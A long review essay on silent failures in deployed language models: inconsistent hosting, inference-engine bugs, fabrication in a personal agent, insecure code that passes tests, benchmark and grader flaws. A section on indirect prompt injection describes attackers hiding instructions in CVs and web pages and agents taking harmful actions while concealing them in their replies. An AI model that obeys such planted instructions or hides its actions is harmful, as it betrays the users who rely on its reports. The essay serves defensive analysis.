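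Most users of large open models pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers. The host chooses the engine, the settings and often the precision of the weights. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 hosts for one family of DeepSeek models. The hosts' listed prices were often close to the developer's, but speed, maximum context length and error handling varied more, so price is a poor guide to what a customer gets. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they did not measure answer quality.

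In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a maths competition 32 times at each of several hosting companies. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%. Azure was using an old version of the serving software vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Every request for high effort ran at medium effort, but customers still got normal replies. Azure fixed this, and within days its score was also 93.3%.

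CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. The most common kind of compression, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. With four bits there are only 16 possible values. If these are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.262 and 0.337 both become 0.3. Mild compression sometimes does little harm, but the errors build up over a long answer. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends testing hosts on competition maths because the long solutions expose compression damage that short benchmarks miss.

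Moonshot AI began testing hosts of its Kimi K2 model after users complained about the model's tool calls. One measure in its *K2 Vendor Verifier* is the share of tool calls in the required format. In the November 2025 results for the September version of K2, the share was 100% at Moonshot and five other hosts but 72% to 73% at four more. Standard vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73%, which suggests that those four hosts did worse because they lacked Moonshot's safeguard against invalid calls.

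The second measure is how closely a host agrees with Moonshot's service on when to call a tool. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged 84% agreement, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The host Groq scored perfectly on format but only 69.52% on agreement, so a customer who checked the format alone would have found nothing wrong. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it has published the test program and half of the test requests, so others can repeat much of the comparison.

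Epoch AI, a research group outside the business, reached a similar conclusion in *Why benchmarking is hard*. It found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in scores for open models. Some hosts cut answers off early or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. When requests for gpt-oss-120b went to Amazon through the routing service OpenRouter, the reasoning setting was lost, so all three levels of effort produced the same performance. Hosts also did worse with newly released models than with established ones. Part of the variation came from visible errors such as refused requests, because Epoch AI counted a question as failed after several unsuccessful attempts.

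Choosing one host does not make the answers repeatable. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero. Through the routing service OpenRouter, the share of sentences that got the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts. The labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware, which is consistent with other users' requests affecting the results.

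Routing software can also lose part of a conversation. Pandey and Singh describe a fault that occurs when two requests from the same conversation arrive almost together. Two processes each read the stored history, add their own message, and save the result. The second save overwrites the first, so one message disappears from the model's context. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because a test of long conversations showed the model losing track of its assigned persona when traffic was heavy.

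### Locating a fault inside the engine

Some of these differences come from bugs in the engines. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 bugs from five engines and sorted their causes into 28 types. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at silent errors. It found 90 in the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had resolved.

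The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked valid. Other errors produced gibberish, different answers to identical inputs, or broken tool calls. The causes were spread across the whole engine:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The engine's general logic, such as how it schedules work | 30.6% |
| The code or settings for a particular model, including its chat template | 25.5% |
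| Low-level GPU routines, such as those for attention | 24.5% |
| Rounding errors with no mistake in the logic | 19.4% |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so the researchers may have counted some errors under more than one cause.

In Google's open model Gemma 3, some layers use a sliding window, which lets each token draw only on recent text, while others can use the whole context. Because of an error, vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on a benchmark of everyday reasoning fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

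The text gave them little help, as one example shows. Asked to total a food order, the model on vLLM correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for chips and $2 for cookies, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. A person reading this would suspect that the model was bad at arithmetic.

Gu and colleagues' program, Ekka, runs the same prompt through the suspect engine and a trusted reference, usually the transformers library, and compares the outputs of their internal components. The engine and the reference divide the work differently, so Ekka uses a language model to match the components and write code that makes their outputs comparable. For example, vLLM does one calculation in a single step that the reference splits into three, so the code joins the reference's three results before comparing them with vLLM's.

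Ekka then has to distinguish a bug from ordinary rounding. Let T be the suspect engine's output for a component, R the reference's output at the same low precision, and F the reference's output at full precision. The error ratio is

distance from T to F ÷ distance from R to F

The denominator measures how much error rounding alone causes. If R is 0.020 away from F and T is 0.024 away, the ratio is 1.2, which is not suspicious. If T is 0.2 away, the ratio is 10. In the researchers' tests, 99% of correct components had ratios below about 1.4, while faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. An error in one component also spoils the input to the next, so Ekka looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high.

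On 17 real errors, Ekka identified the faulty component in 80% of single runs, and 88% of the time with five runs per error. It could name three suspects per run, so these figures overstate how often its first guess was right. Two general programming agents, also allowed three suspects, did clearly worse. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four open errors, which the engines' developers confirmed, although one is among the 17. In another of the four, vLLM had left out Gemma 3's start token, the opposite of Ollama's mistake.

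The researchers could reproduce all 17 errors on their hardware. The method needs a correct reference and a fault that shows up reliably when the prompt runs again, so it is less suited to errors that depend on timing or on other users' requests.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic took weeks to find three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, even though it had a reference to compare against and controlled its own servers. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips.

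| Fault | Began | Models affected | Known share of requests | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | 4 and 12 September |

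The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to have later messages sent to the same wrong servers. The problem was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affecting under 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

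The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third problem had a longer history. Before Claude picks a token, the software discards the very unlikely ones, so it must find the most likely ones quickly. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler had moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. Probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 round to the same number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but differ in 32 bits, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

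In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The software used a faster, approximate search for the most likely tokens, which should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens it kept. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use.

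### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups of users. None of these showed the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a single bad token in a long answer may not change the final result.

The faults were even harder to detect because they affected only a small share of requests. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right, and misrouting cuts this to 45%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by only 0.36 percentage points. The standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 0.95 points, so detecting such a drop reliably would take a larger or more sensitive test. Yet a user stuck on the wrong server would get wrong answers to more than half of these questions. A test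 that doesn't pass through the live routing system can't detect a routing fault, so Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Complaints had begun in early August but at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later, the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw no problem, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to load balancing.

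In Bajaj's terms, at least part of the blindness was incidental. A simple check for unexpected characters can catch a Thai word in an English answer, and Anthropic has since added one to its release process. The compiler bug was harder to identify. Engineers reversed the change for Opus 3 only after noticing matching user reports. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

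## How do errors hide inside agents and other multi-part systems?

When Claude put a Thai word in an English answer, the user could see it. In many systems, nobody reads a model's output directly. It goes to another program or model, and any mistake in it becomes input for the next step. A conventional program usually stops with an error if it receives a sentence when it expects a number, but a language model accepts any text and continues it, so it can turn an error message or another model's guess into a well-written report.

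The style of the text can also discourage checking. Vinay (2025) argues in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that later components and human reviewers treat confident wording as certainty and skip verification. That paper is a conceptual taxonomy without new data, but a detailed record of one working system contains several cases where fluent text hid an error.

### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

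Wu, who coined the term "fail-plausible", runs a personal software assistant that collects notes and articles, has language models summarise them and sends the results to a messaging app. The system uses eight model providers and has about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which it failed while its automatic indicators looked normal.

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

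| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and shut down the monitoring script |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program identified a model's output by line number, so one missing line put the wrong text in the title |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted quota appeared only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
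| Chained fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into industry news |
| Missed steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The quota error shows how a message can lose its meaning as it passes between programs. The provider's reply included the cause, but the first program wrapped that reply in a general 502 error, the second never read the details, and the third kept only the error code and a short phrase. Each program handled the error reasonably, but the alert that reached Wu was useless because it no longer included the cause.

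In another incident, the assistant finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The file name looked ordinary, but the surrounding software had reserved it. If the file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a short code when nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. As a result, every message from the user got an empty reply for 13 hours. Testing each component separately would not have found the error, because each one worked as designed.

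Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, operated the system, wrote the postmortems and assigned the classes, and no independent person checked the classification. Claude also drafted the paper. The sample leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, and the percentages may be very different in another system. The individual incidents are stronger evidence than the percentages because Wu published the full postmortems and traced each cause step by step.

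### From a bad character to an industry crisis

The clearest case of fabrication began in a nightly job that searched about 290 notes for connections. One model call extracted findings from the notes, and a later call combined the findings.

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character, half of a two-part code.
2. A program failed at that character while writing a request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
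3. The software that passes requests to the model providers rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed this message to the same output stream as the model's findings. The script saved everything in that stream as findings.
5. The second model call received the error messages and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

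No such crisis had happened. Wu explains that trouble at a technology platform was the most probable story to fit a set of error codes. By producing that story, the model did what it had been rewarded for in training.

One small change would have broken the chain at the fourth step. Programs on a Mac have two output streams, standard output for results and standard error for diagnostic messages. The script captured only standard output, so adding ` >&2` to the logging command, which sends its messages to standard error, would have kept them out of the saved findings. The malformed character would still have spoiled the request, and the digest would have lacked some notes, but the second model call would have had no error messages to interpret.

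Wu calls the malformed character the trigger and the misdirected log the amplifier. Cleaning up the character would prevent only this error, whereas redirecting the log also keeps out error messages with other causes. Wu made both changes and also instructed the models not to invent facts, but treats those instructions as the last safeguard.

A model can also fabricate from accurate input if it lacks information about where the input came from. In one incident, a watchdog program's alert entered the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model gave invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In another, a job gave the model a list of papers relevant to the user's project as background. The model inferred that the project had been released, and it announced a version that existed only in the project's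 internal change log.

### Code that works but is not secure

Tests can miss flaws in working code, just as readers can miss errors in a believable report. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent frameworks 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known security weakness. Agent frameworks are programs that organise the work of one or more agents, and all seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

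The researchers first checked that the code was valid and passed the available functional tests. They then used a security scanner and a risk score to look for weaknesses in the code that passed. The scanner and score flagged 252 of 1,030 usable runs, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures.

One task was to repair a program that built a command from a user's input and ran it. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe way of running the command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the new code passed. A user could still have made the program run a malicious command.

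Bai and colleagues found three main types of failure. The last column gives their average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type | Cases | What the agent did | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | Left out a necessary protection, often by keeping an unsafe function | 10.7 |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | Added a new weakness, such as a password written into the code | 8.0 |
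| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 17.7 |

The incomplete protections had the highest average risk score. They may also be the hardest to notice, because a reviewer who looks for a safety check will find one. But the score comes from a formula based on risky patterns in the code, and the researchers did not measure how often real attacks would succeed.

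The 170 cases make up about 17% of the runs, but this figure doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose some tasks to find more examples of certain failures. The scanner also misses some weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a 2026 model might do better on the same tasks, but a test that uses only harmless inputs would miss its mistakes too.

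### How omissions spread between agents

Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among agents with different roles, as in a team of programmers. A planner or architect decides what to build, an engineer writes the code, and a reviewer checks it. This should give several chances to catch a mistake, but each agent works largely from what the previous one produced.

In one task, a program had to open files that users requested by name. The planner divided this into reading the file and formatting the reply, but left out the requirement that users must not reach files outside a particular folder. The engineer followed the plan and did not include the restriction. The reviewer checked the program against the plan and approved it.

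Of the 115 silent failures in multi-agent frameworks, 87 began with a planner or architect and passed a reviewer. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents pass on what a program should do more reliably than what it must prevent. That fits the example, since a missing requirement leaves nothing in the plan for the reviewer to question. But the sample contains only weaknesses that reached the final code, so we can't tell from it how many others the reviewers caught.

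Multi-agent frameworks also produced more material to check than single-agent ones. They often wrote configuration files and build scripts that nobody had asked for, and the functional tests might never use them. New weaknesses accounted for 35.7% of the failures in multi-agent frameworks and 20.0% in single-agent ones.

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of tasks. It draws on more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven frameworks and describes 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group concerns the system's design, as when an agent repeats steps it has already finished. The second concerns coordination, as when an agent fails to ask for missing information. The third concerns missing or inadequate checks of the result.

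Wu points out that most failures in MAST are visible in the record as an unfinished task or a wrong answer. The file-reading program would fit MAST's third group if someone knew it was insecure. A study that counted passing the tests as success would not have classified it as a failure.

Having agents check one another can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where agents criticised each other's estimates and a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. Two single cases don't show which arrangement is better overall.

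A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers how mistakes spread through discussion and how groups settle on an answer. It uses only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. To use its categories as warning signs, a developer would also need to know how often the same patterns occur in discussions that end in a correct answer.

### When the input contains instructions

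In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or developer. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that sentence as an instruction even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

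Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent barrier because it receives the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens. Chat templates and training can lead it to give some messages priority, but this only makes the right response more likely. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

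An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction may not reveal this in its final reply, because the same model writes the reply. It can send private data to a stranger and still give the user the summary they asked for. It may even invent a plausible reason for what it did. Many products let users see a record of the agent's actions, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that these records are too long and complex for most people to check.

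In a public competition, 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply did not reveal it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an agent took the harmful action, its reply also met the scenario's remaining criteria, including any for concealment, about 24% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's reply to reveal an attack, though it sometimes does.

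Participants could see the conversation the agent was working on, which real attackers usually can't, so the success rates probably overstate the danger of a single attempt. But an attacker can try many times, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%.

### The state of defences in 2026

Newer models resist these attacks much better in some tests. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

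A good result in one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's February 2026 tests of an older model, Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 57.1%, even with extra safeguards.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to defend against over time, but attackers can invent new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) concludes that the problem is far from solved, although some benchmarks are nearly saturated. Stronger models can write more complex attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases is not enough.

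Attackers already use the method outside the laboratory. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). OpenAI uses automated attacks to find weaknesses in its browser agent before outsiders do, but it wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

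The most dependable protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C recommends restricting its actions with ordinary software rules, and endorses the principle that a model processing someone's text should have no more access than that person would. An agent that reads emails from strangers should therefore not be able to make payments. These limits reduce the damage even if the model follows a hidden instruction and reports nothing, but they make the agent less useful.

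### What happens over a hundred steps

Even without an attacker, a long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose it needs 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 100 succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. To finish without a mistake 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

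The steps in a real task are not independent. The chance that they all succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds if the first did, and so on. Those chances can differ greatly from the average success rate per step. For example, suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of tasks and gets every step of them wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Each step succeeds 99% of the time on average, and the agent completes 99% of the tasks without a mistake, however many steps they have.

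Mistakes that cluster in this way make the simple calculation too pessimistic, but they also weaken the checks. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 10% do when they miss exactly the same errors.

Bai and colleagues found signs that the frameworks share blind spots. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced code with the same kind of weakness, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 confirmed failures. On four tasks, six of the seven frameworks did so. The cause could be the shared model, the similar prompts or the tasks themselves, and the experiment can't separate them. Still, when one copy of a model reviews another copy's work, the two copies' mistakes may not be independent.

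### How recovery helps and conceals

Agents can also correct mistakes. A programming agent may run its code, read the error message and try again, so one bad step need not ruin the task. But this works only for mistakes that the agent or the software around it can detect.

Suppose again that 1% of steps go wrong, and that an automatic check detects nine in ten of those mistakes. One version of the system stops whenever the check finds a mistake. The other repeats the step, and for simplicity the repeat always succeeds. If the steps are independent, the results for a task of 100 steps are:

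| Result | Stop at a detected mistake | Repeat the step |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with an error | 60% | 0% |
| Finishes correctly | 37% | 90% |
| Finishes with a hidden mistake | 4% | 10% |

The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Repeating steps is worthwhile, since far more tasks finish correctly. In both versions, about one finished task in ten contains a hidden mistake, so the second version, which finishes more tasks, delivers more hidden mistakes in total. Its developers also no longer see the frequent errors that would have alerted them to how unreliable the steps were.

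The backup methods in Wu's system hid failures in a similar way. One component couldn't find a file it needed because its developers had assumed the wrong location, so it switched to a mode without filtering and ran that way for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry.

In a weekly review job, the call to the language model failed and a simple text filter took over. The filter sent out leftover headings as if they were the review, and the job's status file still recorded that a language model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

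A safety check can fail in the same way if its designers decide that an error in the check should not stop the job. An automatic tool added validation code to eight of Wu's scripts but left out a line the code needed. The code failed in all eight, the scripts caught the error and continued without validation, and every test still passed.

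## What do benchmarks, automatic graders and finite tests fail to show?

Wu's eight scripts passed every test although their validation code never worked. Tests of language models have similar gaps, and developers rely on those tests to choose models, approve updates and report progress. A benchmark score depends on which questions are included, how many there are, and how a program or person marks the answers. The score can look normal even when there is a fault in any of these.

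### A coding benchmark that stopped measuring coding

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. The repair succeeds if the code then passes two sets of tests that the model doesn't see: those that accompanied the programmer's fix, and older ones that check whether the rest of the program still works.

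Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers for each problem. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure in announcements of new models. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

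OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description asked for. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

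The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The audit doesn't show how many of the 362 problems it didn't cover are also faulty. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests are unlikely to be too strict, but they could be too lenient.

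Some models had information about the problems beyond what the test gave them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem after receiving only its ID. The projects are public, so their code and release notes had probably been in the training data.

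Strict tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, but the two errors don't simply cancel. A model can fail a faulty test with a correct repair it worked out itself, yet pass by recalling the original repair. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation had added, so nobody can correct the old scores.

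OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable.

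This time the faults included tests that checked too little, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Agents make such audits much cheaper, but here they were less likely than the engineers to notice when a test checked too little. Both groups looked only at problems the filter had flagged, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

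### Averages that stay the same

Even with sound questions, a steady average can hide changes in the answers. It can hide poor results for a subgroup, as it did for patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. It can also hide a loss of variety. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system whose accuracy measures looked good while it showed people more and more of the same content. The measures scored each output separately, so they missed the change, as such measures do with mode collapse. Users scrolled away sooner, but the team confirmed the cause only after one or two weeks, when it counted the different creators in each session.

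Pandey gives no data from the real system and illustrates the problem with a simulation instead. Each simulated week has 100 outputs:

| Week | Categories of output | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 |

Pandey set the accuracy in advance, so the flat accuracy is not a finding. The simulation shows only that accuracy and variety can change separately, not how often they do.

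The last column, entropy, is more informative. It measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories, and Pandey recommends it as an early warning. Yet it was higher in week 4 than in week 1, although more than half the categories had disappeared. The formula divides by the logarithm of the number of categories, and the simulation evidently counted only those still in use, so eight equally common categories get the same score as twenty. Dividing by the logarithm of the original twenty would have capped the score for eight categories at 0.69. Counting the categories would also have shown the loss.

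Compressing a model can leave its average benchmark score almost unchanged while changing which questions it gets right. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version compressed to 8 bits on 25,282 benchmark questions. The original scored 42.43% and the compressed version 42.48%, but the result differed on 8.71% of the questions. About 1,100 answers changed from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right. Running the original model a second time changed the result on only 1.31%. The compressed model is worse for a customer whose work resembles the questions that changed from right to wrong.

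Compression may also change the kind of mistakes a model makes. Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, compressed five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and had a larger language model classify 30,000 of their written solutions. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 percentage points, but in the smallest model, the share of wrong answers that came from skipping necessary steps rose from 44% to 78% after compression to 4 bits. A checker built to catch arithmetic slips in the middle of a solution would then catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

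This result is tentative for several reasons. The study also reports that errors carried forward from an early step almost vanished, but another grader agreed with none of the labels in that category. It attributes the changes in reasoning to small model size, yet reasoning changed in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and not in two 7-billion-weight models, so the model family may matter more. Two of the solutions it prints as examples of wrong answers are right, including one that gives 150 miles for a car travelling at 60 miles an hour for two and a half hours. The rise in skipped steps is better supported, since the two graders agreed on about 81% of those labels.

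### When a language model marks the answers

A program can check a sum or run code, but many tasks have no single right answer. Developers often have a language model grade these tasks, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grader's errors then affect the score.

Suppose a grader approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model gets 80% of its answers right, the grader approves

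0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

The score is exactly right, because the two kinds of error cancel. Now suppose an update makes the model more persuasive but less accurate. It gets only 70% right, and the grader approves 45% of the wrong answers because they sound more convincing:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.80

A model could lose, say, ten points of accuracy without any change in its score from an automatic grader. Knowing the grader's average error rate is therefore not enough. A team also needs to know which features of an answer affect the grader, since an update to the model may change those features.

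Automatic graders often compare two answers and pick the better one. Early studies found that they favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers they had written themselves. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether these biases persist in five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in two from 2024. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same pair again unaltered, so that random variation would not count as bias.

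The order of the answers now affects verdicts much less. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older graders, beyond random variation, but at most 6 for any newer one. The effect of length has reversed. The instructions told every grader to ignore length, but GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers padded with redundant sentences, and all five newer graders penalized them, even when the padded answer was still better.

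Other biases have not weakened. The newer graders still changed their verdicts when an answer had an emotional tone or an invented citation. On questions with definite answers, they picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time before the changes in tone and length, and 77% to 84% afterwards. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because the answers originally differed mostly in clarity, and an angry or tearful rewrite can make an answer less clear. Marking down an answer for a fake citation may also be reasonable.

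Cheaper graders could bring back bias from the order of the answers. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation, which makes them about 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. A developer can remove this bias by asking twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaging the probabilities.

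Tests of graders that judge text and images together show less progress. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that many were still sensitive to order and even more sensitive to length. It also found that they tended to score their own answers higher.

### Do graders prefer their own answers?

If a model grades its own answer higher than another model's, its answer may simply be better. Researchers therefore counted how often a grader still preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong or clearly worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in this method. A model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, so it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and would then sometimes pick its own by chance.

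Their control replaces the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The preference for its own answers is then

probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing the other model's wrong answer

On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but subtracting the control left only 6.8 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on a reading test, the same subtraction took the figure from 30.0% to −6.5 points, so it gave the other model's wrong answers a slightly higher chance than its own.

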